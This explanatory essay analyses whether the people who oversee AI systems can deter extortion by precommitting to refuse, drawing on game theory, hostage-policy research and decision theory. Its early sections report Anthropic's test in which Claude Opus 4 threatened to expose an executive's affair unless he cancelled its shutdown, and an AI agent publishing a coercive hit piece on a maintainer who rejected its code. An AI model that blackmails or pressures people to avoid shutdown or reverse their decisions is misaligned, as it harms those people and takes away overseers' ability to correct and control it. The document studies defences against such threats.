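# Precommitting not to yield to extortion as a defense for overseers of AI

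## Extortion and the people who oversee AI

Precommitting against extortion means deciding in advance to refuse any demand an extortioner may make, and making that decision known. Extortioners make threats to get something, so they have little reason to threaten someone who will certainly refuse. Economists and strategists have written about such commitments since the 1950s, and the United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. The strategy may also be useful in supervising artificial intelligence (AI), where some people can switch a system off, and the system or somebody else may want to stop them.

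A threat of this sort came up in a test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the set-up from the company's report on the model. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic's fuller account, *Agentic misalignment*, describes the man as an executive and prints the message that the model sent him. The model warned that if he went ahead with the shutdown, his wife, his superiors and the board would receive documentation of the affair. It then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

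The firm, the engineer and the affair were all fictional. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave models no other way of reaching their goals, and models from other developers made similar threats in it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. The message is still a useful illustration because it contains all the elements needed to discuss extortion.

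Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose to do. Here the concession is a cancelled shutdown, but elsewhere it might be money or access to a computer system. When the threatened harm is exposing a secret, extortion is usually called blackmail. The hard part of the definition is determining what the threatener would otherwise do. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, compares the threatened act with a "default option", roughly what the threatener would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. The case is clear in the test because the model had no use for the affair except as leverage, but it is often harder to tell a threat from a warning.

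The engineer is an overseer, meaning a person or institution with the authority to inspect, correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. A developer's board, outside auditors and government regulators are also overseers.

### Four moves

In an extortion, the threatener makes a demand backed by a threat, the target responds, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press the button if he does not pay.

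| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice gains only if Bob pays, and her gain equals his loss. Once he has refused, pressing the button would leave her with $9,500 instead of $10,000 and would not get her the $1,000. Carrying out the threat therefore hurts both of them, Bob far more than Alice.

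Bob might still pay if he thinks she will press it anyway. Suppose he puts the chance of that at *p*, and trusts her to leave him alone if he pays. Refusing costs him $10,000 × *p* on average and paying costs $1,000, so if he cares only about his average holdings, he pays whenever *p* is above one in ten. A threat does not have to be very believable to work if the harm is much larger than the demand.

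Alice needs credibility. An announcement is credible if the other side believes it because the speaker will have a motive to do as announced, or no choice. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treated this as the threatener's main problem, since carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener and may even be irrational. He listed four solutions: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or either be or appear irrational.

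The engineer's position differs from Bob's in three ways. The model loses almost nothing by sending a few emails, so its threat is more plausible than Ellsberg thought most threats were. But once it is shut down at 5 p.m., it will have no later negotiations in which a reputation for carrying out threats could help it. And if the engineer gives in and cancels the shutdown, the model still has the emails and can make another demand the next day.

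### Why overseers are natural targets

Bob loses his own money whichever way he decides. The engineer, by contrast, loses his marriage and perhaps his job if he refuses, but gives away his employer's control over the system if he yields. This makes an overseer a better target than a private person of the same means, because the extortioner needs only enough leverage to frighten one individual and may gain something worth far more than anything that individual owns.

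Anthropic's scenario depended on the whole decision resting with one frightened man. The emails implied that the model could not ask the chief executive or the rest of the board to overrule him, because they were temporarily out of reach, and that getting him fired would not help much, because his likely successors shared his views. The arrangement is artificial, but any organisation that lets one employee cancel a shutdown has recreated much of it.

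Political economists have studied the same weakness in governments. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policy maker who wants re-election. He chooses good policies in every circumstance if nobody can harass him, but only in some circumstances if pressure groups can. Honest and able leaders may then adopt bad policies, so an institution cannot solve the problem just by appointing people of good character. *Plata o Plomo?* ("Silver or Lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) lets the groups use bribes as well as punishment. It also finds that the prospect of punishment makes public office less attractive, so fewer capable people enter it. If the result carries over to AI oversight, a safety team or an auditor whose staff are easy to threaten would have trouble recruiting.

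These models are theoretical and assume that the threats are credible. The punishment doesn't have to be violent. ProMarket's introduction to an interview with Di Tella mentions smear campaigns and costly litigation.

### Where the threats come from

The extortionist can be an AI system acting for itself, as in the opening case. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside simulations, but it still treats the possibility as a business risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026), the company warns in its stock market listing papers that future Claude models could develop self-preserving or manipulative behaviours.

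The nearest thing to a real case happened in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He closed it because the project requires a human who understands the change to stand behind any new code. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched for information about him and published a long post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh was more a gatekeeper than a full overseer, since he could reject the agent's code but could not switch the agent off. The attack was also not extortion as defined above, because the agent published the post without first making a demand or offering to hold it back in return for something. Lynch and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an attempt to coerce him into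 reversing his decision, and an agent that had found a real secret might have tried extortion instead.

Sometimes a human uses an AI to make a threat, and the target may not be able to tell this from an AI acting on its own. The person who ran MJ Rathbun later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. Based on evidence that included an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity by the agent, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. Shambaugh was the victim of a well-documented incident and still could not be sure, so an overseer with an hour to decide is unlikely to know who is behind a message. This matters because a strategy of refusal can only discourage whoever decides to make the threat. A human operator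 would have to know about the refusal, while for a model, the information would have to reach it and influence what it does.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that retaliation, for instance through criminal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. But prosecutors have to identify a defendant, which may be difficult when an AI agent does the extorting. Shambaugh points out that agents like the one he met run on private computers all over the world, that no company can shut them down, and that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer hosts a given agent.

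An outsider may also threaten an overseer to get a restriction loosened, with no AI involved in the threat. For example, a developer might want a regulator to drop a rule. *Influence by Intimidation* offers a general theory of how firms put this kind of pressure on regulators. A firm lobbies to show the regulator that it can cause political damage later, and the regulator judges how serious the firm is by its commitment to lobbying. The study presents evidence that regulators drop some plans before publishing them and withdraw some published proposals after opposition. Much of this pressure is lawful, and not all of it is extortion.

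A plainer example is extortion by criminals. *Picking AI's brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists extortion and bribes among the ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. An employee who can grant access to the weights is in much the same position as the engineer who can cancel a shutdown.

### Binding oneself

The theory behind a strategy of refusal goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) became one of the founding works on bargaining and deterrence. Its second chapter, first published as the article *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling observed that the other side can exploit a negotiator's option to give way, so the negotiator may do better by removing it, even though having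 more options is better in ordinary life. Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him as a graduate student. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him examples.

His simplest example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller knows this, so the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000 is unconvincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true. If the seller can see the bet and cannot undo it, he must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling.

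Schelling noted two ways this can fail. The seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his commitment. Or the seller might have already committed to a price of $19,000, and then neither can move and there is no sale. Extortioners can also commit themselves in advance.

Schelling's idea lets a potential target defend against a threat before anyone makes it. Protection against extortion, he wrote, depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". He gave the example of his own university, Yale, which denied instructors the power to change a course grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by pressuring them. An engineer who cannot cancel a shutdown after scheduling it has the same protection, provided that the AI system knows this. Schelling noted that obstinacy helps only if the target displays it before the threatener has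 made a commitment, because after that it only ensures that both sides lose.

Precommitment means fixing one's response before the situation arises, so that it can no longer easily be changed. Yale's rule is a strong form because it takes the choice away. A no-concession policy, a standing, announced rule of refusing every demand backed by extortion, is usually weaker. The engineer's employer may have such a policy, but the engineer may still be able to cancel the shutdown at ten to five. In that case, the consequences of breaking the policy are the reason to keep it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a person who publicly declares that she never gives in. She would lose credibility by giving in, so she is more likely to refuse. A loss of that kind may not outweigh an engineer's fear for his marriage.

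So there are two questions. The first is whether the argument for refusal holds when the extortioner may also have made a commitment, or when the threat has come despite the policy and yielding looks less harmful than refusing. The second is whether the institutions that oversee AI could act on the argument. They would have to make their refusal believable, stand by it while a staff member suffers the threatened harm, and be able to bear the consequences.

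## Why a known refusal removes the reason to threaten

A threat is worth making when the target is likely enough to give in that the extortioner's expected gain exceeds the expected loss from a refusal. If each outcome is given a numerical value, this condition can be written as an inequality. A second inequality compares the target's long-run losses from refusing with those from giving in. A policy of refusal makes sense if it lowers the chance of giving in below the extortioner's minimum, and so prevents enough threats to make up for the harm from those that are still made.

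### What the extortioner needs

Suppose an extortioner knows a secret that would ruin an overseer, and always carries out his threat if the overseer refuses. The numbers in this example are on an arbitrary scale.

| What happens | Target | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | 20 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −100 | −1 |

The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* lists the payoff orderings that make a situation extortion, and these numbers satisfy them. The extortioner likes payment best. The target would rather not have been threatened than pay, and carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than if there had been no threat.

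Call the extortioner's gain from payment *D*, the cost of carrying out the threat *c*, the cost of making it *k*, and the chance that the target pays *q*. The extortioner spends *k* in any case, gains *D* with probability *q*, and loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*. On average he comes out ahead if

*qD* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *k* > 0, or equivalently *q* > (*c* + *k*) / (*D* + *c*).

In the table, *D* is 20 and *c* is 1. If sending the message is free, *k* is 0 and the threshold is 1/21, just under 5%. An extortioner who threatens a hundred people, five of whom pay, collects 100 from those five and loses 95 on the rest, for a net gain of 5.

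A target who usually refuses therefore has no protection against this extortioner. If the chance of payment falls from 50% to 10%, the average return on a threat falls from 9.5 to 1.1, but the threat is still worth making. Only the last few percentage points before zero change his decision, so precommitment requires a refusal that extortioners can rely on, rather than a tough attitude. Alice is easier to discourage because pressing the button to back her demand for $1,000 would cost her $500, so she needs a better than one-in-three chance that Bob will pay.

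Raising *k*, the extortioner's cost of making the threat, also helps. If *k* is 5, perhaps because he risks prosecution, the threshold rises from under 5% to about 29%. If *k* is 20, the threat is not worth making even against someone certain to pay.

The harm to the target does not appear in the extortioner's inequality. It matters only indirectly, because people are more likely to give in when they have more to lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a large gap between the harm to the target and the harm to the threatener as a condition for extortion to work well. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, rejects the stronger claim that a credible threat must hurt the other side more than it hurts the person who carries it out. A target will give in to a threat that would hurt the extortioner more if he expects the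 extortioner to carry it out and giving in would hurt him less than the threatened harm.

### What the target needs

Once the threat has arrived, paying costs the target in the table 10 and refusing costs 100. Refusing can only be the cheaper policy if it reduces the number of threats. Let *P* be the cost of a payment and *H* the harm from a threat that the extortioner carries out. Refusal is better when

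(rate of residual threats) × *H* < (rate of threats against a payer) × *P*.

Residual threats are those that still arrive when the target is known to refuse. If the target loses 10 by paying (*P*) and 100 when a threat is carried out (*H*), refusing is better as long as fewer than 10% of the threats a payer would face still arrive. For example, a target who would face twenty threats as a payer loses 200 by paying each time. Refusing loses 100 if one threat still arrives, but 300 if three do, which is worse than paying.

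The rate of threats against someone who pays is easy to underestimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages other people to try, so meeting a $10,000 demand may cost much more than $10,000. Repeat demands from the same extortioner also add to that rate.

The extortioner can make a policy of refusal harder to justify by asking for less. Suppose he reduces his demand to a tenth, so that payment costs the target 1 and brings him 2. Refusal is then the better policy only if fewer than 1% of threats still arrive, and most people would find it hard to be sure of that. But because he now gains less from each payment, the extortioner needs a one-in-three chance of being paid for the threat to be worthwhile, up from one in twenty-one.

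Whether an overseer should refuse depends on whose losses the inequality counts. In the opening case, all of *H* falls on the engineer and almost all of *P* on his employer. If the engineer counts only his own losses, he should give in, even if refusing would prevent nearly every future threat. For the employer, *P* may be enormous and *H* is harm to one employee, so it should refuse even if that deters few threats. The institution therefore has a reason to adopt a no-concession policy that the engineer lacks, and it needs some way to make the policy bind whoever receives the threat.

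### Extortioners whom a refusal does not deter

The argument assumes that the extortioner wants only the concession, would rather not carry out the threat, and knows the target's policy.

Some people who make threats want more than what they demand. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, note that a fanatical group may take hostages even when it believes the government's pledge not to negotiate, because a failed mission still advertises its cause or makes martyrs of its members. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, distinguishes the "kidnapper", who takes hostages only if he expects the government to meet his demands, from the "killer", who always takes hostages and kills them even if the government gives in. A known refusal deters only the kidnapper.

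Laster's distinction also applies to the threats a refuser still receives. If refusal has discouraged everyone who only wanted payment, the remaining threats come disproportionately from people who want to do harm, and paying them may not prevent it. The target's inequality assumes that paying prevents the harm. When it doesn't, a target who pays loses both *P* and *H*, which strengthens the case for refusing even though refusal doesn't deter these people.

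In the extortioner's inequality, *c* is lower if he benefits from carrying out the threat, for example through publicity, revenge, or a reputation for ruthlessness that will help with the next victim. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members, who may gain respect by carrying out threats, although the essay tentatively concludes that such displays hurt the threatener more often than they help. If *c* and *k* are both zero, the extortioner loses nothing by threatening someone certain to refuse, so any chance of payment is a reason to go ahead. If *c* is negative and outweighs *k*, he gains even when he knows the target will refuse. Refusal then doesn't deter him, and only a higher cost of making or carrying out the threat can help.

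This is an uncomfortable result for overseers, because both costs were close to zero for the model in Anthropic's test.

When *c* is high, the extortioner, like Alice, has no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal. The economist Reinhard Selten built this into a 1976 model of kidnapping, which *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes and extends. A kidnapper names a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. In Selten's version, killing never improves the kidnapper's position, so the threat works only because he might kill irrationally. The chance of that is zero if the family offers the full ransom, and it rises linearly as the offer falls, reaching a maximum, *a*, if the family offers nothing.

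Selten worked out that the kidnapper's best demand is the largest one that the family will still pay in full. If *a* is the chance that he will kill the hostage when offered nothing, he can expect a ransom worth *a*/(1 + *a*) of the value that the family puts on avoiding the hostage's death, after allowing for the chance that the police recover the money. When *a* is a quarter, this comes to a fifth. He gains from kidnapping if that sum is greater than his expected loss from arrest. If the family were certain to offer nothing, he could only lose, so he would not take a hostage. But once he has the hostage, the family does best to pay, so it would need to have bound itself beforehand to refuse.

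Bluffing changes both inequalities. If the extortioner in the table carries out only half of the threats that targets refuse, his average cost per refusal halves and he needs only a 2.4% chance of payment. The average harm from refusing also halves, so the target can tolerate twice as many residual threats, 20% instead of 10%.

The *q* that matters is the extortioner's estimate, whatever the target privately intends. Sandler and Arce describe an early model in which terrorists judge how much a government is likely to concede from its past concessions. An extortioner who has no such record, or who cannot tell one target from another, will use the average for similar targets. Suppose an outsider has damaging material on all twenty members of a safety team. Nineteen would never give in, but the outsider does not know which one would pay. The average chance of payment is 5%, so with the payoffs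 in the table it is worth threatening any of them. The nineteen do not benefit from being firm until the team can make the twentieth refuse as well, or make it pointless to demand anything from him.

### Building a reputation for refusing

Targets who face a series of extortioners might make their refusal known by example, suffering the harm from the first few threats to discourage the rest. Whether this can work is a well-known problem in game theory. In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a chain with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Opening a competing shop corresponds to making a threat, sharing the market to giving in, and starting a price war to refusing.

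Backward induction, which reasons from the last town back to the first, implies that the chain never fights and every rival enters. In the last town, no further rivals are watching, so the chain has no reason to fight, and the last rival enters. In the second-to-last town, a price war would be costly and would not change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the others. In an earlier version of *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this conflict a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning".

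Milgrom and Roberts (1982) observe in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a chain that had fought every previous rival would not deter the next one, which would still expect it to share the market. They trace this to the assumption of common knowledge, under which every player knows for certain that sharing is the chain's best reply, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that the outcome changes if rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain can then gain by imitating a strong one. If it shares even once, everyone learns that it is weak and all later rivals enter, so it fights early in the series. Rivals expect this and stay out. In one of the paper's examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong keeps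 rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

That example is more encouraging than the extortion game warrants. Under Kreps and Wilson's rule, a rival stays out if the probability that the chain is strong exceeds *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left and 1 − *b* is the minimum chance of a peaceful reception that makes entry worthwhile. In their example *b* is one half, so a rival needs an even chance. The extortioner in the table needs only a 1/21 chance of being paid, so *b* is 20/21. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the target always refuses would then deter him only if at least 142 encounters remained, and a one-in-ten chance only if at least 48 did. The true figures are probably higher, because the rule assumes that an ordinary chain gains more from being left alone than it loses in a price war. In the table, however, refusing leaves the target 90 worse off than paying, and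 avoiding a threat leaves it only 10 better off. When carrying out a threat does the extortioner little harm, a target needs either a very long series of encounters or a much better reason for others to believe it will refuse.

The target must also care enough about the future. Losing an extra 90 now to save 10 each time is worthwhile only if it prevents more than nine later payments. If the target gives each encounter a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, that fraction must be above 0.9, even if a single refusal would end all threats. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies greater sacrifices, when there will be more occasions to use it and when the future matters more. A large developer or a regulator might therefore benefit from a reputation for refusing, but an engineer who expects to face only one such threat in his life would not.

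Their model also suits an institution better than Kreps and Wilson's, because it does not require anybody to enjoy fighting. It only requires rivals to suspect that the firm may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting, and a regulator with a written policy could plausibly raise that suspicion. Very little doubt is needed. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can work even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, so long as none is sure that the others know it.

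The protection is incomplete in both papers. Milgrom and Roberts allow for rivals who would enter even if they were certain of a price war, which is the same problem as the killer who ignores refusal. When Kreps and Wilson make the chain and a single persistent rival unsure about each other, the rival also has a reputation to protect. The game becomes a form of Chicken, in which each side keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give up first. A repeat extortioner who punishes every refusal in order to seem unyielding would put the target in that position.

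### Governments and hostage-takers

Economists have examined a policy of refusal most directly in the case of hostage-taking. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In their model, as Sandler and Arce describe it, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

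The terrorists attack if their expected payoff is positive. Suppose they succeed in taking hostages with probability *s*, and let *F*, *M* and *N* be the values to them of a failed attempt, of having their demands met, and of holding hostages while the government refuses. With *q* again the chance of a concession, they attack if

(1 − *s*)*F* + *s*[*qM* + (1 − *q*)*N*] > 0.

If the government is certain to refuse, *q* is zero and *M* drops out. Terrorists who care only about their demands then have nothing to gain and do not attack. But if the publicity makes *N* positive, the pledge alone may not stop them. With *F* at −5, *N* at 3 and a 70% chance of successfully taking hostages, for example, the expected payoff is 0.6, so they attack despite certain refusal. If better protection cuts the chance to 50%, the payoff falls to −1 and they do not attack. Similarly, an AI developer could keep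 a model away from material it could use as leverage, such as the emails about the affair.

The pledge never to negotiate with terrorists works as intended only under narrow conditions. Sandler and Arce list four: the terrorists must believe the pledge, both sides must know the payoffs, the terrorists must gain only from concessions, and protection must be good enough to prevent hostage-taking. They consider each doubtful in practice. Laster adds that governments with such policies have spent heavily on protection and still suffered attacks, and that a government cannot know how much harm refusing would do before it knows who the hostages will be.

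*To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* presents a model even less favourable to refusal, in which a strict policy of non-negotiation never lowers the government's costs. In this model, the government's costs rise faster during a conflict than those of the group opposing it, and democratic governments in particular are likely to want an early end. A regulator that can wait longer than the party threatening it would be in a better position than that government.

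Lapan and Sandler argue that pledges fail because they are time-inconsistent. A government may sincerely want to refuse when it announces the policy but no longer want to when it faces a demand. If the hostages are important enough, refusing does the government more harm than conceding, even counting the damage that conceding does to its reputation. Sandler and Arce give two examples. Israel, a firm advocate of refusal, was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. To prevent such reversals, they write, a government would have to give up its discretion, for example through a constitutional amendment or a severe penalty for breaking the pledge.

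## Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

A government that pledges not to yield to terrorists, then yields once they hold hostages, may be reasoning correctly, though it may look weak. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, mostly accept that a target is better off if extortioners expect it to refuse. They disagree about whether a target that is threatened anyway should refuse.

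### A program that only payment can stop

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pose this question with a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it sends the target a letter, and only he can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay, and she predicts his behavior perfectly. The question is whether he should pay once the letter arrives.

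The set-up rules out bluffing, because the harm will follow automatically. It also makes the blackmailer easy to discourage. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, holding the past fixed. The program is already running, and the target cannot change that. Paying would cost him $1,000 and refusing would cost him $1,000,000, so a CDT agent pays.

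An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. An act can be evidence of things it does not cause, which is why EDT and CDT sometimes disagree. The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put money in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent takes just the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

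In Mechanical Blackmail, however, EDT and CDT agents both pay. The target already knows that the program is running, so to an EDT agent, paying indicates only that he will lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict that both kinds of agent will pay, so she runs the program against them, and each loses $1,000. She would have left them alone if they were disposed to refuse.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, on the forum LessWrong. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain how this kind of reasoning deals with a blackmailer. Before checking whether it has been blackmailed, the agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. It would receive a blackmail letter and lose $1,000 if its policy were to pay, but would receive no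 letter if its policy were to refuse. It therefore chooses to refuse, and it still refuses if it then finds that a letter has arrived.

Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, leads to the same answer. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other giving it too. So when an FDT agent imagines paying, it also imagines that the blackmailer foresaw this and ran the program, for a loss of $1,000. When it imagines refusing, it imagines that she foresaw that and never ran the program, so refusing looks better even after the letter has arrived.

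| Theory | What the agent compares | Response to the letter | Loss to a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of paying and refusing from now on | Pays | $1,000 |
| EDT | How good it would be to learn that it had paid or refused | Pays | $1,000 |
| UDT | The two policies, as they looked before the letter | Refuses | $0 |
| FDT | What would happen if its procedure led to paying or refusing, including in the blackmailer's forecast | Refuses | $0 |

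### When the predictor can be wrong

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never runs the program against someone who would refuse, so an FDT agent never suffers the consequences of refusing. A blackmailer who makes mistakes is a harder case. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. An agent who would pay always receives the letter and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse receives it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, which is $900 on average. Because refusing loses less on average, the FDT agent refuses even after the letter arrives, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost the full $1,000,000.

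The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%. Above that rate, an FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, but this must be a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

So even an FDT agent does not always refuse. If the blackmailer threatens everyone she expects will pay, the break-even error rate is the demand divided by the harm, as it was for residual threats. If she sends her letters regardless of what the target will do, refusing does not prevent the threat, so the FDT agent pays.

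An earlier problem, Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, has very different proportions. The victim is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once the virus is deployed, the system can prevent the crash only by wiring the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only when quite sure of payment. A CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher knows this from the code and therefore deploys the virus.

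If this researcher were fallible, refusing would be the better policy as long as fewer than two-thirds of refusers received the threat by mistake.

### Committing before the prediction

A CDT agent would also like to be an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if such an agent knew someone was about to steal its source code, it would pay to bind itself to refuse blackmail, because doing so before the theft would influence the thief's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both CDT and EDT agents would buy such a commitment before Mechanical Blackmail. Against a perfect predictor, the commitment saves $1,000, so it is worth buying at any lower price.

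Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory (FDT) on the grounds that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the foresight and resources that binding requires. They find it strange that a correct theory of choice would advise people to stop using it. Some causal decision theorists reply that what is rational changes over time.

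Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows how much the timing matters. The researcher steals the system's original source code, and the system then has a chance to reprogram itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. If the system would reprogram itself to refuse, the researcher can deduce this from the old code and will leave it alone. But a CDT agent does not reprogram itself. The researcher's prediction is based on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, so the agent concludes that binding itself would not change the prediction and would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

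A UDT agent reprograms itself. It chooses policies in advance and also assumes that identical algorithms produce identical outputs, so it expects the researcher's copy of it to make the same decision.

### A good disposition and a bad act

The philosopher David Gauthier had already used a version of the argument from precommitment in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka in which a scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. The scholar is good at detecting intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By morning, drinking can only hurt you, so Kavka thought it would be irrational. But if you know this at midnight, you will find it hard to intend to drink the toxin, and you lose the million.

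Gauthier thinks you should drink. He observes that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the scholar. He concludes that it must be rational to decide to drink it and do so without the straps, which is an easier way to get the same million. More generally, he argues that people should judge a way of deliberating by how well their lives go when they use it, including the opportunities it opens up. His other example is a farmer who needs a neighbour's help with the harvest and is about to retire to Florida. If the farmer decides each act by its consequences from then on, he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely promise to, and both farmers harvest alone.

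In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit applies this kind of reasoning to threats to show what is wrong with it. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", so he becomes one. Then the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that he means it. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to die for a coconut.

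Parfit reports that Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse, but later decided that people need not stand by a disposition that has made their lives worse. Parfit therefore changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. The disposition has then done him more good than harm, so under Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die. To make this harder to accept, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring that the disposition still be useful when the man acts. But then it would also be rational to break promises secretly whenever one gains by it, and Gauthier wanted to show that it is not.

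In another of Parfit's examples, which he names after Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit agrees that taking the drug is rational. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which is irrational even though his insanity is useful.

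This shows that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, but it is not a close parallel to refusing blackmail. The robber gives up because he has seen the man take the drug, and burning the manuscripts adds nothing. A blackmailer who predicts behaviour, however, stays away because the target would refuse, so only a target who really would refuse is protected. The useful disposition to refuse leads to a harmful refusal only when the predictor makes a mistake, as the man with the bomb does. An FDT agent would allow for such mistakes in advance, and on the island it would count a life of slavery, as well as the coconut, among the losses from giving in.

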